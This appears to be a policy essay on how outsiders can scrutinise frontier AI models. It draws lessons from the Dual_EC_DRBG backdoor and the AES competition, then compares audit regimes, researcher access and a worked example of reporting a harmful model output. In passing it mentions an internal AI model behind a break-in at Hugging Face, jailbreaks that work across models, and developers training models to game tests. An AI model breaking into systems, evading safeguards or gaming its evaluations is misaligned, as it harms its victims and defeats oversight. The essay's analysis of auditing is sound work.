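Computers need unpredictable numbers to make keys. In June 2006 NIST published a standard with four ways to generate these numbers, one of which, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA. Dual_EC_DRBG uses two fixed points on a curve, P and Q. Anyone can multiply a point by a whole number, but working out which number somebody used is impractical.

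The generator keeps a secret number s. It outputs most of the horizontal coordinate of sQ, and the horizontal coordinate of sP becomes the next secret number. Suppose whoever chose the points knows a number d for which P = dQ. That person can recover sQ from an output, after at most 65,536 guesses at the missing 16 bits, and multiply it by d:

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP.

This reveals the next secret number and so allows them to predict later outputs, including those that users turn into keys.

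In 2004, a NIST employee asked an industry colleague where Q, a constant in the Dual EC random number generator, came from. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) quotes the colleague's reply that the NSA had "kyboshed" the idea of generating Q in a more trustworthy way and forbidden him to discuss it publicly. In 2006, before NIST finished the standard, academics showed that the generator's outputs were not properly random, but NIST published the standard anyway.

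Two Microsoft researchers, Shumow and Ferguson, then worked out the possible back door from the published design. They presented it at a conference in August 2007, in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90 Dual Ec Prng*. In *The Strange Story of Dual_EC_DRBG* that November, Schneier (2007) advised people not to use the generator under any circumstances. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret number, and it kept the generator in the standard.

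In September 2013 newspapers reported on classified memos that appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. By then dozens of commercial products offered the generator, and it was the default in a widely used library from RSA Security. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that made the generator the default.

Since d has never become public, outsiders can't prove that the NSA has it. A former NSA official said the agency wanted the generator for its own use and was happy for others to choose their own points. However, NIST's rules allowed certification only with the points in the standard. Bernstein and colleagues took part in tests that replaced those points with ones whose d they knew. A small group of computers then broke connections made with RSA and Microsoft software, taking from about two seconds to three hours.

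The NSA influenced the design of both DES and the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG without telling the public why. Outsiders suspected a backdoor in each. They were wrong about the DES tables but, as far as anyone can tell, right about the generator's constant Q. Because the agency did not explain its choices, they had no way to tell the two cases apart.

Publishing the design was enough for outsiders to find the danger within 14 months of the final standard, but companies kept using the design for another six years. NIST had also come under a form of capture by another part of the government. According to Threatpost, a later panel of outside experts found that NIST had relied too much on the NSA's cryptographers and should have paid more attention to outside criticism. The Register (2014) quotes the panel's recommendation that NIST be able to assess the NSA's advice "and reject it when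 warranted".

### An open competition

NIST had already used a more open process to replace DES. In 1997 it invited anyone to submit a cipher for the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) if they published the design and let everyone use it for free. It first checked that the NSA had no objection. It had no money for outside research, so it offered the winner the honour of having their cipher become the national standard.

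NIST accepted entries for the Advanced Encryption Standard from fifteen teams around the world. The teams had a reason to look for faults in one another's designs, and other cryptographers joined in. After a first round of public analysis, NIST chose five finalists (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 2001, *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard*). In October 2000 it picked Rijndael, by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen (Jackson, 2000, *NIST selects algorithm for a new Advanced Encryption Standard*).

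The AES competition's success is good evidence for open review, but Smid points out that academic expertise in cryptography had grown greatly since DES. The same contest in 1974 might have produced a cipher that differential cryptanalysis could break, because few people outside IBM and the NSA knew of the attack.

### Ciphers, models and tests

A good cipher protects messages even when an attacker knows everything except the key, so its design can be published without helping attackers. Releasing a frontier model's weights, however, gives everyone the model's abilities, including the dangerous ones. The difference is slightly smaller for Skipjack, because the government feared that criminals would use the cipher to build strong encryption devices without escrow. Even so, the history of ciphers doesn't justify releasing the weights of a model that can break into company networks.

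Cryptography and frontier AI also differ in how much time they allow for review. NIST took five years to choose and approve AES, which was reasonable for a standard meant to last decades. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra about two months apart, and at that pace a developer would release about 30 models in five years. Open review can be fast. Outsiders made progress on Skipjack within days, but they had the complete design and didn't need anyone's permission to work on it.

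Cryptographers also count an attack as successful in theory if it takes fewer steps than trying every key, and other specialists can check the argument on paper. AI evaluators have no similarly clear test for whether a model is dangerous, and a model's success rate varies with the harness and from one run to the next.

The closest parallel to differential cryptanalysis, an attack that works on many ciphers, is a jailbreak that works on many models. Keeping the attack secret did not hurt users of DES, because its designers had already made it resistant, but it left other ciphers exposed. An evaluator that doesn't publish a jailbreak needs to tell every affected developer about it, or it protects only some of the public.

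The case for openness applies better to test methods than to models. A scoring rule can outlast many models, and publishing it gives nobody a new capability. The evaluator can treat its questions like a cryptographic key, keeping them secret and replacing them if they leak. Outsiders could then find a fault like the one in Singapore's scoring software without seeing the questions or the model. This would not work for every method. Attackers could use a published technique for defeating safeguards, and a developer that knows how a test works can train its model on similar tasks.

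Dual_EC_DRBG also shows the risk of relying on unexplained numbers, such as the NSA's classified threshold for covered frontier models. Shumow and Ferguson could question the constant Q because NIST had published it, whereas outside researchers cannot see the classified threshold.

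## Which arrangements combine deep access with wide scrutiny?

Developers can't safely open dangerous models to everyone the way NIST opened the AES ciphers, so lawmakers and researchers have looked for ways to give a few people deep access while letting many others question what they find. Some of these are already law in Europe, Illinois and California, while others are proposals or voluntary promises.

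### The European code and the Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act binds companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), by Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, contains much of the practical detail for the riskiest models. Developers can follow the code as evidence, but not conclusive proof, that they comply with the Act. Its main rule on outside testing, as quoted in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, is that developers will ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations".

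According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, a developer can skip the outside evaluation by showing either that the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies or that the developer could not appoint a qualified evaluator. The second exemption is awkward because qualified evaluators are likely to be scarcest for unusual dangers, which a developer's own staff may also know least about.

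The code also provides for outside testing after release. Developers agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to a model, including its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. They publish the criteria for choosing these evaluators and promise not to retaliate against those who test responsibly and publish what they find. This comes close to combining deep access with wide scrutiny, but the developer still picks the evaluators and initially decides how many are enough.

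The public sees much less than the regulator under the reporting commitments reproduced in *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial online copy by one of the code's vice-chairs. Before putting a model on the market, a developer sends a report on its risks and safeguards to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models. The developer publishes a summary only "as necessary".

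Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. If a company's documents are not enough to judge whether it complies, the Commission can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model and its source code. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

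Neither CAISSI nor AISI has a comparable power. But the Commission's reach depends largely on companies wanting to sell in Europe. A developer that offers a model only to American organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, may never put it on the European market.

### Audits in Illinois and a registry in California

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 6 July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers. The law applies in full to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using over 10²⁶ computing operations. From 2028, each company must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a weapon that kills more than 50 people. It must also hire a third party every year to audit whether it complies with the law.

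Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor can see all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may require the auditor to read these on its premises and take no copies or notes. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the audit's result.

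The auditor examines the company's conduct and doesn't have to test a model. If a company's plan promises a biological test before every launch, the auditor can confirm that the test took place, but the Act does not require anyone to check whether the questions were hard enough. A company could therefore pass by fully following a weak plan.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency agency and attorney general. The company makes the redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and has to describe what kind of information it removed and why. The Act gives officials no clear right to the unredacted report, although one clause refers to the possibility that they may hold a copy. If they don't have one, nobody outside the company and its auditor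 can tell whether the redactions are fair.

From 2029, California will require anyone who sells or conducts audits of the AI controls that state law requires to join a public registry (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). The rule does not require any developer to have an audit.

Registered auditors may not assess their own work or assign anyone who had an important role in the matter at the audited company during the previous 12 months. An earlier version of the bill also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final law forbids seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit, so auditors can still hope to be hired soon after it ends.

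The auditor must list anything within the audit's scope that it could not examine, but it gives the report to the company, and the law does not require anyone to publish it. The public can see who the auditors are and how they say they work. Anyone can report an auditor for misconduct.

Even a registry is expensive. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports that the responsible agency estimated an earlier version of the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, and the upper figure equals CAISSI's entire budget.

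California also has a voluntary scheme. SB 813, which takes effect in January, sets up verification organisations that must be expert and independent of the companies whose AI systems they assess, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

### Two proposals for choosing the examiners

In Illinois the developer picks its own auditor, and under Executive Order 14409 the NSA helps write the test and applies it. The Federation of American Scientists proposes putting federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, between the developers and the American agencies. The Defense Department would appoint these centres to assess the government's standards for testing models, and cleared agencies would still make the final decision.

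These centres are better protected against capture by industry than against political control. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money. But they rely on government funding and already work with the agencies whose tests they would check.

Under the same proposal, NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners, the organisations that get a covered model early. The criteria would be based on what each organisation does, so a university that maintains software for power stations could argue that it qualifies.

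The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors, collect a fee from developers who opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. Developers could then no longer try one contractor after another until one gave them a favourable report.

The weak point is that the fee is optional. If five developers each pay $2 million, the clearinghouse has $10 million a year. If one leaves, either the budget falls to $8 million or the other four have to pay $2.5 million each. The developer that expects the worst audit has the most reason to leave. According to the proposal, recent Supreme Court decisions will also make federal agencies less independent of the president. That is a reason to let private auditors do the testing, but the government would oversee the clearinghouse too, exposing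 it to the same pressure.

### Saying how deep an audit went

A reader of any of these audits needs to know how much the auditor could see. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels:

| Level | Length | Main access | What it could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, written reasoning, a few internal documents | Deliberate concealment, and abilities that need skilled elicitation | $300,000–600,000 |
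| 2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access, records of decisions, staff interviews | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | White-box access and authority to examine anything | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus surprise inspections and checks on hardware | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

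They recommend the first level for all frontier developers and the second for the leading ones. In January 2026, they considered the fourth level infeasible. They call their cost estimates very uncertain. Some of them work for METR and Apollo Research, whose main work is testing models, so they stand to benefit from more auditing.

Their main warning is that an auditor can assess one model correctly and still misjudge the company. A developer may have many versions in use, and the one with the best safeguards is often the easiest to audit. An audit confined to OpenAI's products, for example, would not have examined the internal research model mainly responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face.

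From the second level upwards, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests and checks that the model it examined is the one customers use. The company's board, and in some cases a regulator, gets the full report, while the public gets a summary or redacted version. If the company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion.

A second-level audit would cost at least as much as Illinois's maximum fine for a first violation. Levi and colleagues put that maximum at $1 million, and at $3 million for later violations. A large developer would probably comply anyway to protect its reputation, but the fine alone gives it little reason to pay for a thorough audit.

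### Vetted access for researchers

All these designs rely on a small number of examiners. European law has a way to admit more, but so far only for online platforms and search engines. Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a researcher who wants a large platform's non-public data applies to a national regulator, which decides whether the platform must provide it. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can keep the data secure and publish their results free of charge. The platform can ask for changes to protect its trade secrets or security, but it can't reject a researcher for having criticised it.

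Researchers have been able to apply for non-public data under the scheme only since October 2025. That December the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data, which is a separate right under the same article. The case had taken two years. If a similar dispute over an AI model took as long, a developer that released a model every two months would release 12 before the researcher got a ruling.

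A legislature could use the same kind of vetting for access to AI models, with permissions that depend on the project. A psychologist studying how a chatbot answers distressed users needs a fixed version of the product, a high usage limit and an assurance that the company won't close her account. A computer scientist looking for hidden behaviour also needs to fine-tune the model and control the exact text it receives. Only a few cleared people would use a version without safeguards, perhaps in a room at the company.

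This would also limit the risk of leaks, since most researchers would have a login that the developer can cancel. But the regulator would need technical staff to judge the applications, and a developer could still comply slowly or replace the model halfway through a study.

### Promises from the developers

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, meaning outsiders who work inside the company, and OpenAI pledged to match it. An embedded evaluator can see how the company makes a decision as well as what it later reports. If staff dropped a difficult test shortly before a launch, an embedded evaluator would be more likely to notice than an auditor who arrived a year later. But the company chooses whom to invite. A contract like Apollo's with OpenAI can at least limit what the company may remove from the findings.

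Six technology companies signed a White House accord later that month. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls and an outside auditor. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. A company that dropped its auditor would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure, as well as a fine in Illinois.

### The designs side by side

The entries on leaks below are rough judgements, based mainly on how many people would have deep access.

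| Design | Depth | Examiners | Exposure to leaks | Independence | Reproducibility | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code and Commission powers | Can include versions with few safeguards | A few per model | Medium | Developer picks its evaluators, Commission picks its own | Commission can order a new evaluation | Summaries where necessary |
| Illinois audits | Company records, with no duty to test models | One auditor per developer | Low | Developer picks and pays the auditor | No second auditor | Summary and redacted report |
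| California's registry | Sets no level | Any registered auditor | Depends on the audit | Rules on jobs and conflicts of interest | Auditor keeps its evidence for 10 years | Auditors' details, not their findings |
| Federal research centres | Classified tests | A handful of centres | Low | Strong against developers, weaker against government | One centre could check another | Criteria for trusted partners |
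| Clearinghouse | Depends on its standards | Many accredited firms | Medium | Strong while developers stay in | Could assign a second auditor | Depends on its standards |
| Second-level audit | Grey-box | A lead auditor and specialists | Medium | Disclosed terms and waiting periods between jobs | Repeats some company tests | Summary or redacted report |
| Vetted researchers | Varies with the project | Possibly hundreds | Medium | A regulator decides | Good if the developer keeps old versions | Free publications |
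| Embedded evaluators | Potentially very deep | Very few | Low | Developer is the host | Poor | Whatever the contract allows |

Vetted access is the only design that brings in many people with different interests, and the one most likely to find harms that no official has thought of. It can't safely give all of them the deepest access. The Commission can demand that access, but it will have few experts. The two approaches would work well together because a regulator that already approves researchers could pass their most worrying findings to a team with deeper access.

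Independence depends mostly on who chooses the examiner. The clearinghouse handles this better than the Illinois law, but the Illinois law has the advantage that developers can't opt out. A state could combine the two by keeping the compulsory audit and letting a neutral body assign the auditor.

Reproducibility gets the least attention. Few of these designs require anyone to repeat an examiner's test, although repeating it would often cost much less than running it the first time.

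### One finding, from report to publication

Suppose a plant scientist in Brazil pays for an ordinary account. After two weeks and a few hundred dollars in queries, she discovers that a released model, when asked in Portuguese for greenhouse advice, explains how to make a crop fungus resist treatment. She reports it through a graded system, in which each specialist at the later steps costs about $250,000 a year, or $4,800 a week.

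She may already have broken the terms of use and, without a safe harbour, could lose her account. Her report may also be overlooked among mistaken ones. If 40 reports arrive in a year and all go through the steps described below, at about $173,000 each, they will cost $6.9 million, more than two-thirds of CAISSI's budget. A specialist could instead screen the reports, spending two days on each at a total cost of about $77,000, and forward the ten most worrying. But if four of the 40 are serious and the specialist has a 10 per cent chance of dismissing each of them, there is a 34 per cent chance that at least one will be dismissed (1 − 0.9⁴).

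Her report gets through, and four cleared specialists spend six weeks on it, which costs $115,000. They know which answers would work, and they have a version of the model without safeguards. That version gives usable instructions in 12 of 40 attempts, compared with 2 of 40 for the public version. The scientist could not have measured the unguarded version's rate. This step fails if the developer refuses to supply that version, as it may in the United States and Britain. It also fails if the flaw is outside the team's remit, as bias in medical advice would be for CAISSI.

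Two specialists from another body then rerun the test in four weeks, for $38,000, and get 9 successes in 40. The standard error of the difference between the two teams' results is about 10 percentage points, so a gap of 7.5 points is no cause for concern. The developer has to keep the old version of the model available for the rerun. The second team also needs to write its own scoring software, so that it doesn't repeat any mistakes the first team made.

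Two people spend the last fortnight on a redacted report, for $19,000. It gives both teams' results and the test conditions but leaves out the scientist's wording and the model's instructions. Whoever controls the redactions could also remove the embarrassing parts, such as the two successes with the safeguards on. That would be harder if the cleared teams decided what is dangerous to publish and the developer could only identify trade secrets.

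The three official steps take 84 days, and the safe-harbour proposal would usually let a researcher publish after 90. That leaves only six days for delays, so a month's pause like AISI's in 2026 would push the official steps past the deadline. The deadline is still useful because it gives the official teams a reason to hurry and lets the scientist warn people if no report appears. When a report does appear, she can't check the 12 successes in 40, but she has seen the model's original answer and can object publicly if the report plays it down.
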